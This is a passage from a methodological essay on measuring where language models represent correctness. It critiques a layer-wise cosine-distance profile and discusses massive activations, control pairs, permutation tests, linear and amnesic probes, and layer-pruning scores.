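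Rao also doesn't say whether his "sequence-mean hidden state" includes the first token, or whether he wrapped the 30 texts in the model's chat format, which would put more identical tokens before every edit. In some models, leaving out the marker at the start changes the geometry. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B have massive activations with the marker and none without it. In Mistral-7B, Oh and colleagues found them on the marker when it was present and on the first full stop when it was missing. Two researchers who measure δ on the same texts could get different profiles because their tokenizer settings differ.

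### Evidence that pooling hides differences

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, compared concepts such as synonyms by averaging the states of all tokens. In the models that read from left to right, this gave a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for practically any pair of words, including random ones. He traced the problem to one token near the start whose state dominated the average, and excluded position 0 from then on.

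A similarity that rounds to 1.000 means a distance below 0.0005. Rao's δ is below 0.0005 at every layer from 1 to 11, so values this small are not even evidence that a correct text and its incorrect counterpart are closer than unrelated words would be. The comparison is rough, because Cárdenas Piepereit made his observation while debugging, on other models and with very short inputs, where each token makes up a larger share of the average.

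Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a related result about the states of a single text. If these states form the rows of a matrix, the largest squared singular value, σ₁², is the greatest total that their squared components along any one direction can reach. Let M be the squared norm of the first token's state and R the sum of the squared norms of all the others. Let α be the share of R that lies along the first token's direction. Then

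σ₁² ≥ M + αR

The proof uses the first token's own direction. Along it, that token contributes M and the others contribute αR, out of a total of M + R over all directions. The direction with the largest share therefore holds at least (M + αR) / (M + R) of the total. In the example above, if the other tokens' states are also perpendicular to each other, then α is 0 and R is 100 at the early layer and 40,000 at the late one, so a single direction holds at least 99.9% of the total at the early layer and 80% at the late one.

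They also tested the cause in Llama 3 8B by deleting what layer 0's feed-forward network adds to the first token. The first token's norm then stayed within twice that of the other tokens, when it is normally at least 100 times as large. A measure of how evenly the hidden states spread over different directions stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. This is good evidence that the first token shapes the geometry of the whole text's hidden states. But they didn't measure distances between texts, so the test supports the dilution account only indirectly.

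The same intervention would be a poor way to correct δ, because the model depends on its massive activations. When Oh and colleagues zeroed the weights behind the five largest values in Llama 3 8B, its average perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 8.2 to 123. Leaving the first token out of the average when computing δ corrects the measurement without altering the model.

### Dominant coordinates and the last state

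A few coordinates can dominate cosine similarity even when no single token does. The cosine is a sum of one term per coordinate, so each coordinate's contribution can be measured. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) measured these contributions in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, whose hidden states have 768 coordinates. In two late layers of XLNet, one coordinate contributed over 99% of the average similarity between random tokens.

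A coordinate can dominate the similarity between hidden states in two ways. If it is large but constant, it pushes all similarities towards 1, while differences between pairs still reflect the other coordinates. If it varies a lot, it determines which pairs appear similar. In the final layer of XLNet, similarities computed without the most dominant coordinate explained only 3% of the variation in the original similarities. The first token's massive activations affect δ as large, constant coordinates do. A large δ at a late layer could come from coordinates that vary a lot, with a handful of them producing most of the distance.

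Those coordinates may have little effect on the model's output. Zeroing the dominant ones in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the predictions. Sun, Chen and colleagues did cause a collapse by zeroing massive activations, but they did so in an early layer, where nearly the whole network still had to use them. They also found that massive activations occupy different coordinates from "outlier features", which are large on many tokens. None of LLaMA2-7B's ten outlier features coincides with a massive activation. Dropping the first token may therefore still leave a few coordinates dominant on the other tokens.

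The last entry in the profile has a further complication. After the final layer, a Llama model normalises each token's state before converting it into predictions:

normalised h = √4096 × h / |h|

After normalisation, the model multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. Some common software returns the last hidden state after this step, and Rao doesn't specify which version he used. Before the learned scale, normalisation gives every token a norm of 64, so the first token counts no more than any other. If there are nine other tokens of equal norm, this alone raises δ in the example's late layer from 0.004 to between 0.018 and 0.02. The tripling at layer 31 could come from normalisation, from the cancellation of the first token's large values, or from new differences that the last layer adds. Only new differences would support Rao's view that the final layers refine meaning.

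### Differences accumulate

Like the residual stream itself, the difference between two runs is a running sum. Let D(ℓ) be the difference between the summed states that enter layer ℓ, and g(j) the difference between what layer j adds in the two runs. Then

D(ℓ) = D(0) + g(0) + g(1) + … + g(ℓ−1)

D(0) is the difference between the embeddings, and later layers add to it. δ depends on this accumulated difference and on the norm of the pooled state, so it can jump at a layer that changes the norm but adds nothing to the difference.

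Suppose that layer 10 writes a difference of norm 40 and that every other layer adds the same vectors in both runs. From layer 10 onwards, the first token has norm 400, the other tokens sum to a vector of norm 200, and δ stays at 0.004. The last layer then removes the first token's contribution, and δ rises to 0.02. A ranking by δ would put the last layer first, although it changed both runs identically and layer 10 wrote the entire difference. Conversely, a layer that writes a new difference will lower δ if it also writes something much larger that both texts share.

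Rao's profile rises at every step from layer 1. This could be because each layer contributes, because later layers amplify a few early differences, or because the hidden states of the other tokens grow relative to the first token's. The profile can't separate these cases because it records neither the norm of the difference nor the norm of the pooled state.

### Which corrections work

The simplest correction, and the best one to try first, is to leave out every token before the edit, including the first. These tokens are the same in both inputs, so removing them discards no information about the difference. Researchers can find the edit by comparing the two lists of tokens, without any reference texts. Leaving out the earlier tokens also removes most of the dependence on where the edit occurs. In models that put massive activations on full stops or certain words, a very large hidden state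 may remain after the edit, so researchers should check the norms of the remaining tokens.

*Knowing but Not Correcting* scaled each token's state to norm 1 before averaging, which limits the first token to an equal share. This is also closer to what the model does, since each layer normalises every token separately before processing it and never averages them. The first token's large norm therefore obscures differences at other tokens only in an average of unscaled states, not in what the next layer processes. Scaling still leaves the identical tokens in the average, so it works best when they are also excluded.

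Centring subtracts an average state, computed over many texts, from each pooled state. It works poorly here if the texts differ in token count. A first token of norm 400 adds 80 to the mean-pooled state of a 5-token text and 20 to that of a 20-token text. Subtracting the average of 50 leaves a magnitude of 30 in each, still far more than the 2 that the other tokens might contribute at an early layer. Centring on the two texts of a single pair is worse, because it turns them into exact opposites and always gives a cosine distance of 2. Timkey and van Schijndel found that centring helped in most layers of their models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates also varied a lot.

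Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. It worked best of the four methods compared, improving agreement with human judgements of word similarity in nearly every layer. Removing the seven strongest directions failed in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Replacing each value with its rank helped everywhere, though often less than standardising, and it doesn't need the reference texts that standardising does. For Llama 3.1 8B, standardising would require 4,096 means and standard deviations for each layer, and Rao's 30 short texts are too few to estimate them well. Standardising also gives equal weight to coordinates that the model hardly uses, and better agreement about word similarity does not guarantee that the corrected distance tracks correctness.

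Such corrections may still be necessary after excluding the first token. Cárdenas Piepereit excluded position 0 when comparing representations between Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, but one standard measure of alignment still gave about 0.01 for the trained models and 0.8 for untrained ones, the reverse of the expected order. He attributes this to a few coordinates with huge values. A measure based on which items are nearest neighbours gave the expected order.

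Comparing hidden states at a single token avoids pooling. The final token is a common choice, but a shared token soon after the edit is often better. In "Water freezes at 0°C" and "Water freezes at 4°C", the "C" is the same in both texts. Its embeddings are identical, so any difference at a later layer must have reached it through attention. But one token's hidden state may contain little of what the model has computed, and the choice of token can change the profile.

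None of these corrections shows which layer created a difference. To find that layer, researchers can measure g(ℓ), the difference between what one layer adds in the two runs. In the example where layer 10 creates the whole difference, g is 40 at layer 10 and zero everywhere else. Real results will rarely be this clean, because once the texts differ in the stream, almost every later layer receives different inputs and so writes different outputs, even if it only copies or rescales what is already there. A layer that erases an earlier difference also has a large g, but its g(ℓ) points in the opposite direction to D(ℓ). The norms of g also tend to grow with depth as the states do, so researchers should report g both as it is and as a fraction of the layer's whole update.

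## Separating correctness from other differences between inputs

Even without geometric distortions, δ would reflect any difference between two texts, not only a difference in truth. In the two sentences about water, one digit may be more common in writing than the other, and the model probably assigns the wrong sentence a lower probability. To attribute a distance to correctness, a researcher needs control pairs that differ in these other ways but not in truth, and Rao included none.

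### Controls for the water sentences

A token's surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If a model gives "0" a probability of 60% and "4" a probability of 2% after "Water freezes at", their surprises are 0.5 and 3.9. False statements tend to contain more surprising tokens than true ones, since models learn from texts that are mostly correct about common facts.

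The simplest controls stay close to the original pair:

| Pair | First text | Second text | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and wrong | Water freezes at 0°C | Water freezes at 4°C | Digit, truth |
| Both correct | Water freezes at 0°C | Water freezes at 32°F | Number, unit |
| Both wrong | Water freezes at 4°C | Water freezes at 7°C | Digit |
| Equal edit, truth unchanged | Water is liquid at 4°C | Water is liquid at 7°C | Digit |

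Suppose the original pair has a distance of 0.0050 at some layer and the liquid-water pair has 0.0045. Swapping a digit could then account for nine tenths of the original distance. The pair with two wrong freezing points shows the effect of the same swap when both texts are surprising. The pair with two correct freezing points is less useful because no other digit makes the sentence true, so the edit also has to change the unit.

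Neither digit-swap control contains a 0, which may have an unusual embedding. A crossed design solves this by using each digit in one true and one false sentence. Water happens to be densest at about 4°C:

| | 0°C | 4°C |
|---|---|---|
| Water freezes at … | correct | wrong |
| Water is densest at … | wrong | correct |

All four texts end in "C", so one can compare the hidden states there and avoid pooling. For fact k, the contrast at a given layer is

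v_k = ½ [h(freezes, 4) + h(densest, 0)] − ½ [h(freezes, 0) + h(densest, 4)]

Each digit and each phrase occurs once among the wrong texts and once among the correct ones, so their individual contributions cancel and only the effect of combining them remains. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) applies this principle to 10,720 short arguments, which are either valid or invalid and contain a rule whose second half is either affirmative or negative. Each of the four combinations has 2,680 arguments, so validity is independent of whether the second half of the rule is affirmative or negative.

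A layer can make v_k nonzero just by linking particular words, such as "freezes" and the number after it, without representing whether the statement is true. Such effects should point in different directions for different facts, whereas a general representation of correctness should shift the hidden states in the same direction for every fact. The contrast therefore needs many facts, and the test should measure how well their directions agree.

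### A permutation test

Scale each v_k to length 1, average the K vectors, and take the squared length of the average:

T = |(1/K) Σ v_k|²

T is 1 if all the contrasts point the same way and about 1/K if they are unrelated. If correctness has no consistent effect, the labels "correct" and "wrong" are arbitrary within each fact, and swapping them reverses the sign of v_k. A permutation test computes T for every pattern of reversals. The p-value is the share of patterns that give a T at least as large as the T from the original labels.

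If three facts have contrasts (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8), their average is (0.8, −0.07) and T is 0.64. Reversing only the first contrast lowers T to 0.02, reversing only the second lowers it to 0.29, and reversing only the third lowers it to 0.38. Reversing two contrasts gives the same T as reversing only the remaining one, so there are four distinct patterns. The real T is the largest of the four values, so the p-value is 1/4.

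K facts give 2^(K−1) distinct patterns of exchanged labels. With 15 facts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/16,384, but with five it is 1/16, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so Rao's five pairs per domain would be too few to test each domain separately. Exchanging labels would not test δ, because the cosine distance between two texts is the same in either order.

A joint test of the 32 layers applies each pattern of reversals at every layer and records the largest T across the layers. A layer is significant if its real T exceeds 95% of these maxima. Dependence between neighbouring layers invalidates Rao's p-value but not this test, because this test treats each fact as an observation.

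A small p-value rules out chance but not confounds. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) trained probes on a model's hidden states to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning tasks. At layer 32 of 41 the probes were right every time, and a test with 5,000 permutations gave p < 0.0002, but the format of the tasks explained the whole result.

Crossing doesn't remove surprise as a confound, because "freezes" and "0°C" occur together more often than "freezes" and "4°C". *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2026) found that the directions for "valid" and "plausible" in hidden states are strongly aligned, and that adding the plausibility direction to the states biased the models' judgements of validity. Familiarity also matters. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* tested 16 models and found that assertions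 about unfamiliar entities shifted the boundary of a truth probe more than statements from well-known fiction did.

Logic tasks can separate validity from plausibility by including valid and invalid arguments with both plausible and implausible conclusions. For example, "All fish are birds, and all birds can read, so all fish can read" is valid, but its conclusion is absurd. I know of no equally clean design for plain facts, because a model that assigns a higher probability to the wrong freezing point than to the right one may have learned the wrong fact.

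### Control pairs in earlier studies

Safety researchers compared matched and unmatched pairs before Rao did. In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers at which a chat model begins to distinguish malicious requests from normal ones. They measured the similarity between two normal requests and between a normal and a malicious request, and looked for the depth at which the two similarity curves separate. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) makes a similar comparison. It draws the pairs at random and averages the cosine similarity of their last-token hidden states at every layer. Normal and malicious requests were much further apart than two normal requests on different subjects.

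The comparison lacks pairs of two malicious requests, and these affect what the gap means. Scale every hidden state to length 1, and let μ_N and μ_M be the average scaled states of normal and malicious requests. The average cosine distances are then

- normal and normal: 1 − |μ_N|²
- normal and malicious: 1 − μ_N · μ_M
- malicious and malicious: 1 − |μ_M|²

Subtracting half the sum of the two same-group distances from the mixed distance leaves ½|μ_N − μ_M|², which measures only how far apart the group averages are. Suppose |μ_N|² is 0.9 and μ_M points the same way but is 10% shorter, because malicious requests are more varied. The mixed distance is then 0.19, almost twice the normal distance of 0.10, but the malicious distance is 0.271, so the corrected gap is only 0.0045. To locate the layers precisely, Li and colleagues supplemented the curves by scaling the layers' parameters and using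 the model's tendency to refuse harmless requests.

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, used a control for word order. They measured the cosine distance between the hidden states of one word in two meanings, such as "bank" in a sentence about a river and in one about money. Their control compared a word across reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". They ran it only on Llama-3.2-3B:

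| Layers | Median distance, homonyms | Median distance, reordered sentences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 0.483 | 0.113 | 0.370 |
| 7–16 | 0.546 | 0.223 | 0.323 |
| 17–27 | 0.482 | 0.190 | 0.292 |

The homonym distance was larger than the control distance at every layer, so word order alone can't explain it. But subtracting the control changes which layers rank highest. The raw distance peaks in the middle layers, while the excess over the control is largest in the early layers and then declines. This excess is a difference between medians, so it is only a rough measure.

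The control is also too easy, because reordered sentences contain the same words while the homonym sentences share little besides the homonym. A stricter control would compare "bank" in two different sentences about money. Without it, some of the excess could come from the surrounding words rather than the change of meaning.

### Wrong texts and wrong answers

In all these designs, the experimenter writes the texts and knows which are wrong before the model reads them. In many other studies, the model writes the answers, and the experimenter then marks them as correct or incorrect and compares the hidden states from the two groups. The two approaches measure different things, and *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* warns that results from synthetic true and false statements may not carry over to text that a model generates.

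Even when the experimenter supplies the text, "correct" can refer to the reasoning or to the answer. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) gave reasoning models worked solutions and trained a probe to tell valid from invalid reasoning. The probe was right about 89% of the time at layer 18, but its accuracy stayed near chance on solutions that reached a valid answer by invalid reasoning, even when the training data included such solutions. If the wrong derivations in Rao's mathematical pairs also end in wrong results, δ can't distinguish errors in reasoning from errors in the result.

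When the model writes the answer, the two groups differ in much more than correctness. The correct answers mostly belong to easier questions, and they may be shorter or better formatted. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted whether the program the model was about to write would pass its tests. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct case above a random incorrect one, was 0.881, where 0.5 is chance. Prompt length alone gave 0.657. No error exists before the program is written, so the probe must be predicting success, perhaps from the difficulty of the task, whereas δ compares texts in which the error is already present.

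### Movement during a model's own answer

The main predictor in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* combines movement between tokens and movement between layers into one score for a whole answer. Let h(t, ℓ) be the state of the t-th generated token after layer ℓ:

time(t, ℓ) = |h(t, ℓ) − h(t−1, ℓ)|

depth(t, ℓ) = |h(t, ℓ) − h(t, ℓ−1)|

w(t, ℓ) = exp(depth(t, ℓ)) / Σ_k exp(depth(t, k))

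StALT = average over t of Σ_ℓ w(t, ℓ) × time(t, ℓ)

StALT stands for "spatiotemporal amplitude of latent transition". The weights w are largest for the layers that change a token's state most. They grow exponentially with the size of the change, so a layer that changes the state by 60 gets about 22,000 times the weight of one that changes it by 50. If the changes are that large, the score for each token depends almost entirely on one layer.

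These are some of the AUCs on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems:

| Score, with higher values predicting "correct" | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| StALT | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Shortness of the answer | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Straight-line distance between successive tokens | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Cosine similarity between successive tokens | 0.16 | 0.65 |

Cosine similarity's AUC of 0.16 is far from chance. Similarity falls as distance rises, so the two scores should rank inputs in opposite orders. Reversing the cosine score turns 0.16 into 0.84, slightly better than straight-line distance. On MATH-500, a harder set of problems, straight-line distance still leads on the three Qwen3 models after the reversal, but only by 0.03 to 0.05. Most of its apparent advantage over cosine therefore comes from the sign of the cosine score, which weakens the paper's conclusion that on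 reasoning models such as Qwen3 the signal lies mainly in the length of the movement and not in its direction.

The sign also differs between models. Correct answers involve more movement between tokens in Qwen3-8B and less in Llama, so anyone using such a score has to choose its direction on separate data.

On GSM8K, answer length predicts correctness about as well as StALT does. But StALT measures more than length, since it still predicted correctness among Qwen3-4B's answers of similar length on MATH-500. It also doesn't simply track accuracy. When Qwen3-4B was fine-tuned on worked solutions and tested on the same problems, its accuracy rose slightly while StALT fell steadily.

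Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, measured movement between reasoning steps. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to number its steps on GSM8K and took the last layer's hidden state just before each step and before the final answer:

| Transition | Straight-line distance, correct | Straight-line distance, incorrect | Cosine distance, correct | Cosine distance, incorrect |
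|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 to step 2 | 170.1 | 169.8 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Second-last to last step | 79.9 | 75.7 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Last step to answer | 115.0 | 101.6 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

Correct and incorrect solutions start alike and separate near the end, where the correct ones move further. STALT reports less movement in correct answers for the same model and benchmark, but it averages over neighbouring tokens and all layers. The direction of the effect therefore depends on how movement is measured.

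Classifiers trained on the late steps predicted correctness with an average AUC of 0.83 across layers and a peak of 0.87 at layer 29, while early steps gave about 0.63. The hidden state just before the answer gave 0.81 without any information about movement, so most of the signal is in that state and the path to it adds little. The number of steps alone gave 0.65, so the classifiers detected more than solution length. But there was only one solution per question, so the correct and incorrect groups contained different questions and may have differed in difficulty.

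Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Makes Might*, controlled for difficulty by comparing several solutions to the same problem. They had Qwen3-4B attempt each of 1,000 problems ten times and compared last-layer states at three positions. At the token just before the marker that opens the final answer, the states of two correct solutions tended to be more similar than those of a correct and a wrong solution, or of two wrong solutions. At the start of the answer, similarities were close to 1 in all three groups of pairs. At the end of the response, the groups overlapped, so comparing only the last token would have missed the separation.

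Correct solutions to a problem share an answer and wrong ones often don't, so the greater similarity between the hidden states of correct solutions could come from the model preparing to write the same number. Pairs of solutions with the same wrong answer would test this. On one competition problem, a trained version of the model gave the correct answer, 104, in 11 of 32 attempts and the wrong answer 291 in eight, which makes 55 correct pairs and 28 pairs with the same wrong answer. If the hidden states are equally similar in both sets of pairs, the similarity reflects the shared answer rather than correctness.

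They also rewarded the model during training for making its correct solutions more similar at that token, which raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 41.7% to 49.7%. Rewarding it for increasing the distance between correct and incorrect solutions brought no improvement, with an average of 41.2%. A larger distance is therefore not useful in itself, at least when training imposes it on the last layer.

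Visible features of an answer can predict whether it is correct better than hidden states can. Muttenthaler, Augenstein and Bjerva (2020) found in *Unsupervised Evaluation for Question Answering with Transformers* that the tokens of an answer had more similar hidden states when a small model, DistilBERT, answered correctly. The difference was clearest in the last two of its six layers. But on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, a classifier using only these similarities had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 49%, while one using mostly simple features, such as the answer's length and its word overlap with the question, reached 87%. On a set of subjective questions, the classifier using similarities scored higher, with 69% against 62%.

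Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found the same problem in newer models. When a 4-billion-parameter model wrote conclusions from logical premises, ten features of the visible text predicted correctness with an AUC of about 0.95, while probes on the model's hidden states reached about 0.82. Many wrong answers were fragments or half-conclusions, so the text alone was enough to identify them as wrong.

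### Probes and their controls

The simplest probe is linear. It learns a vector w and a number b from labelled hidden states, computes w · h + b for a new state h, and classifies the text as correct if the result is positive. Rao's 30 texts give only 30 points in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where a linear probe can almost always fit any labels, even random ones. Only its accuracy on texts outside the training set is therefore evidence that the hidden states distinguish correct texts from incorrect ones. The two texts of a minimal pair must both be in the training set or both be in the test set.

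Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019. They gave each word a random label, then trained one probe to predict the labels and another to predict a real property, such as part of speech. They called the difference in accuracy selectivity. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) explains that control tasks test whether a result reflects the hidden states or the probe's own capacity. A powerful probe may do well on both tasks because it memorises which word has which label. High selectivity doesn't rule out confounds, because the probe may be detecting digits, sentence format or surprise instead of correctness, and these are also real properties of the text.

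Villuri and colleagues tested for such confounds more directly. They gave models logical premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Each wrong conclusion differed from a correct one by a single change of meaning, such as a negation. They trained probes on 29 logical structures and tested them on a thirtieth, repeating this for all 30. They also trained probes on hidden states from inputs without the premises, where a probe that detects validity should fail.

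| AUC in Qwen3-0.6B | With premises | Conclusion alone |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 0.962 | 0.817 |
| Candidates with exchanged roles | 0.915 | 0.592 |

Much of the overall signal thus comes from the conclusion's plausibility. A probe could recognise negated conclusions with an AUC of 0.933 without seeing any premises. When the wrong candidate used the same words as the right one with their roles exchanged, most of the signal depended on the premises. Rao could adapt the control without premises by deleting "Water freezes at" and measuring the distance between "0°C" and "4°C".

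### Readable but missing from the answer

Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to all 1,200 balanced questions in this experiment, so its accuracy was 50%. The probe's AUC on the same questions was 0.964. This is the clearest recent case of a model whose hidden states distinguish correct from incorrect even though its answers don't.

Villuri and colleagues found that the model's output scores already distinguished valid from invalid conclusions. The score for "yes" minus the score for "no" separated the two with an AUC of 0.887. But this margin was positive for every question, so the model always answered "yes". On average, the margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, the threshold at which the answer would change. Moving that threshold by a fixed amount raised accuracy to 81%. Showing the model four worked examples had nearly the same effect, because it centred the margins around zero.

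Larger models needed the repair less. The 4-billion-parameter version answered 93% of the questions correctly. The 8-billion version scored lower, at 85%, partly because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither "yes" nor "no". Only the smallest model here combined near-perfect probes with chance-level answers, so this isn't a general feature of language models.

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in a 9-billion-parameter base model. The model answered "yes" almost every time, but a probe could recover the right answer for short chains of logical relations with an AUC of up to 1.00. On reworded problems, the AUC at layer 26 fell from 0.98 for chains of length 16 to 0.54 for chains of length 256. The paper notes that other hidden states or a nonlinear probe might still have held the answer.

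In other cases, as in the small network with three internal units, the model doesn't use the readable information at all. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) cites experiments by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes recovered properties that a model's task didn't require, even when those properties were synthetic noise.

Elazar and colleagues (2021) addressed this with amnesic probing, which deletes a property from the hidden states and checks whether the model's predictions change. If w is a probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the deletion is

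h′ = h − (h · w) w

Iterative nullspace projection deletes the part of the hidden state that a linear probe reads, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until no linear probe succeeds. "Amnesic Probing" (Elazar et al., 2021) applied this method to BERT and found that a probe's accuracy did not predict how much the deletion harmed the model's predictions. Deleting a direction can also remove other information that lies along it, so a fair test compares the effect with that of deleting the same number of random directions.

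### What a probe adds to δ

A probe relies on a direction that the errors share, so it can rank layers in the opposite order to δ. Suppose the hidden states have norm 100 at two layers. At the first layer, every error shifts the state by 1 in the same direction, and the states of both correct and incorrect texts vary along that direction with a standard deviation of 0.5. δ is only about 0.00005, but a probe can reach an AUC of 0.92. At the second layer, each error shifts the state by 10 in its own direction, unrelated to the others. δ is 100 times larger, but a probe for correctness would do no better than chance on new errors.

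A probe is also less affected by large values that are the same in every text, because the number b offsets them. It works with unpaired texts too, although pairs make confounds easier to control.

Probes can therefore lead to different conclusions about the layers. In *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether its answers to mathematics problems were correct. They tried five layers from the middle of the network to the last and found no significant difference between them. The token's position mattered more, and predictions were better near the end of the answer. Over roughly the same layers, Rao's δ grows about 20-fold. The comparison is indirect, because Piotrowski and colleagues used the model's own answers while Rao used prepared texts,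 but it suggests that a layer with a much larger δ need not contain more readable information about correctness.

Probes share δ's main weakness for locating a computation. The residual stream accumulates the layers' outputs, so a probe can succeed long after the layer that computed the information. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) trains classifiers on the changes between layers instead of the states themselves. These classifiers relied less on particular words than ordinary probes did and performed better on several benchmarks. Changes between layers are also a better guide to where information enters the stream, but showing whether the model uses that information requires intervening on the hidden states.

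## Removing layers and comparing the damage with cosine scores

The most direct way to test whether a layer matters is to remove it and measure how much worse the model performs. This takes a separate evaluation for every layer, so researchers who prune models often use a score that takes less compute and, like δ, depends on the cosine between hidden states. Comparing that score with the measured damage shows that it can be misleading about which layers matter, and some of the same problems apply to δ.

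### Ways to remove a layer

Researchers bypass a layer by passing its input on unchanged, so that h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ). The layer normally adds a correction f(h(ℓ)), so bypassing it replaces that correction with zero. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes several other replacements. Mean replacement uses the average correction over many texts, resampled replacement uses the correction from a randomly chosen text, and optimal replacement uses the constant that damages the model least.

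Suppose a layer adds (5, 1) to the state of every correct text and (5, −1) to the state of every incorrect one. Zero replacement removes both numbers. If half of the reference texts are correct, mean replacement adds (5, 0), which keeps the 5 but removes the difference between correct and incorrect texts. Resampled replacement adds (5, 1) or (5, −1) at random, so the second number has the wrong sign for about half of the texts.

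*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resampled replacement delete only the information that varies across the reference texts. Zero replacement also deletes constants. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, one that is always 5 and one that varies with the text. If later layers need the 5, zero replacement damages the model on every task, even if nothing uses the second number. Models rely on massive activations as constants in the same way. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value, and repeats its main experiments with mean replacement.

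### Comparing a layer's input with its output

The cheaper score measures how much a layer turns the vectors that pass through it:

score(ℓ) = 1 − average of cos(h(ℓ), h(ℓ+1))

The average covers all tokens in a set of calibration texts. *Drop-Then-Recovery* (2026) calls this input-output cosine score "Block Influence" and credits it to ShortGPT, an earlier pruning study. A layer whose output equals its input scores 0, and removing it changes nothing. Pruners first remove the layers that score close to 0, assuming that removing them changes little. One forward pass per text is enough to score every layer.

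The input-output score compares the states of one text before and after a layer, while δ compares the states of two texts at the same depth. Suppose a one-token correct text has the state (10, 1, 0) and its incorrect counterpart has (10, −1, 0), which gives a δ of 0.02. If the next layer adds nothing, its input-output score is 0, but δ after that layer is still 0.02. If the layer adds (0, 0, 30) to both states, its input-output score is 0.68, and δ falls to 0.002.

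The input-output score also treats each token separately before averaging, so a very long first-token vector can't dominate it as it can dominate δ.

Shao, Wang and Fang (2026), in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, used both kinds of comparison. They compared different questions, and translations of the same question, at each layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They also compared neighbouring layers and called a layer "idle" if the similarity exceeded 0.94. In one case, the similarity exceeded 0.95 for every layer from 23 to 28. Rao ranked the same six layers of a closely related model among the ten most important, so a layer can evidently have a large δ while hardly changing its input.

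### A layer that scores near zero and decides the answer

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues prove in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* that a layer with a low input-output score can still be essential. For any set of distinct labelled texts and any positive score, however small, there is a transformer that classifies every text correctly and whose lowest-scoring layer has exactly that score. Removing this layer makes the transformer misclassify every text.

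Their simplest construction has three layers and hidden states of three numbers. In the version below, the two free parameters are 1 and 100. The network answers "yes" if the first number of the final state is larger than the second, and the correct answer is always "yes".

| Step | State | Input-output score | State if layer 1 is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 1, 0) | | (0, 1, 0) |
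| Layer 0 adds 100 to the third number | (0, 1, 100) | 0.99 | (0, 1, 100) |
| Layer 1 adds 1 to the first number | (1, 1, 100) | 0.00005 | (0, 1, 100) |
| Layer 2 multiplies the first number by 101 and subtracts 100 from the third | (101, 1, 0) | 0.99 | (0, 1, 0) |

Layer 1 has by far the lowest score, but removing it leaves the first number at 0 and changes the answer to "no". Layer 0 scores 0.99, and the answer is still correct without it because the final state is (101, 1, −100).

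The construction works only if a later layer amplifies the small change, as layer 2 does, and some dimensions are irrelevant to the output, like the third number here. That number raises the scores of layers 0 and 2. It also lowers the score of layer 1, because adding 1 to a vector of length 100 barely changes its direction. Without the third number, layer 1 would turn (0, 1) into (1, 1) and score 0.29.

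Both conditions also apply to δ. Suppose layer 1 adds its 1 only to correct texts. After layer 1, the correct text has the state (1, 1, 100) and the incorrect one has (0, 1, 100), so δ is 0.00005. After layer 2, the states are (101, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and δ is 0.99. Ranking by δ would put layer 2 above layer 1, although layer 1 introduced the distinction. δ can also be large when the two states differ mainly in numbers that no later step uses.

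The theorem shows that such networks exist, but not that training produces them. Massive activations in Llama models do resemble the third number, but they occur on only a few tokens.

### How well the score predicts damage in trained models

To find out how often the score fails in practice, Hinostroza and colleagues removed layers one at a time from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo, and tested each model on ten datasets covering web text, code, mathematics and common sense. They measured damage as the share of above-chance accuracy that the model loses:

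relevance = 1 − (accuracy without the layer − chance) / (full accuracy − chance)

For example, suppose a model scores 80% on questions with four options, where guessing would score 25%, and 36% without some layer. That layer's relevance is 1 − (36 − 25)/(80 − 25) = 0.8. A layer has negative relevance if removing it raises the model's score.

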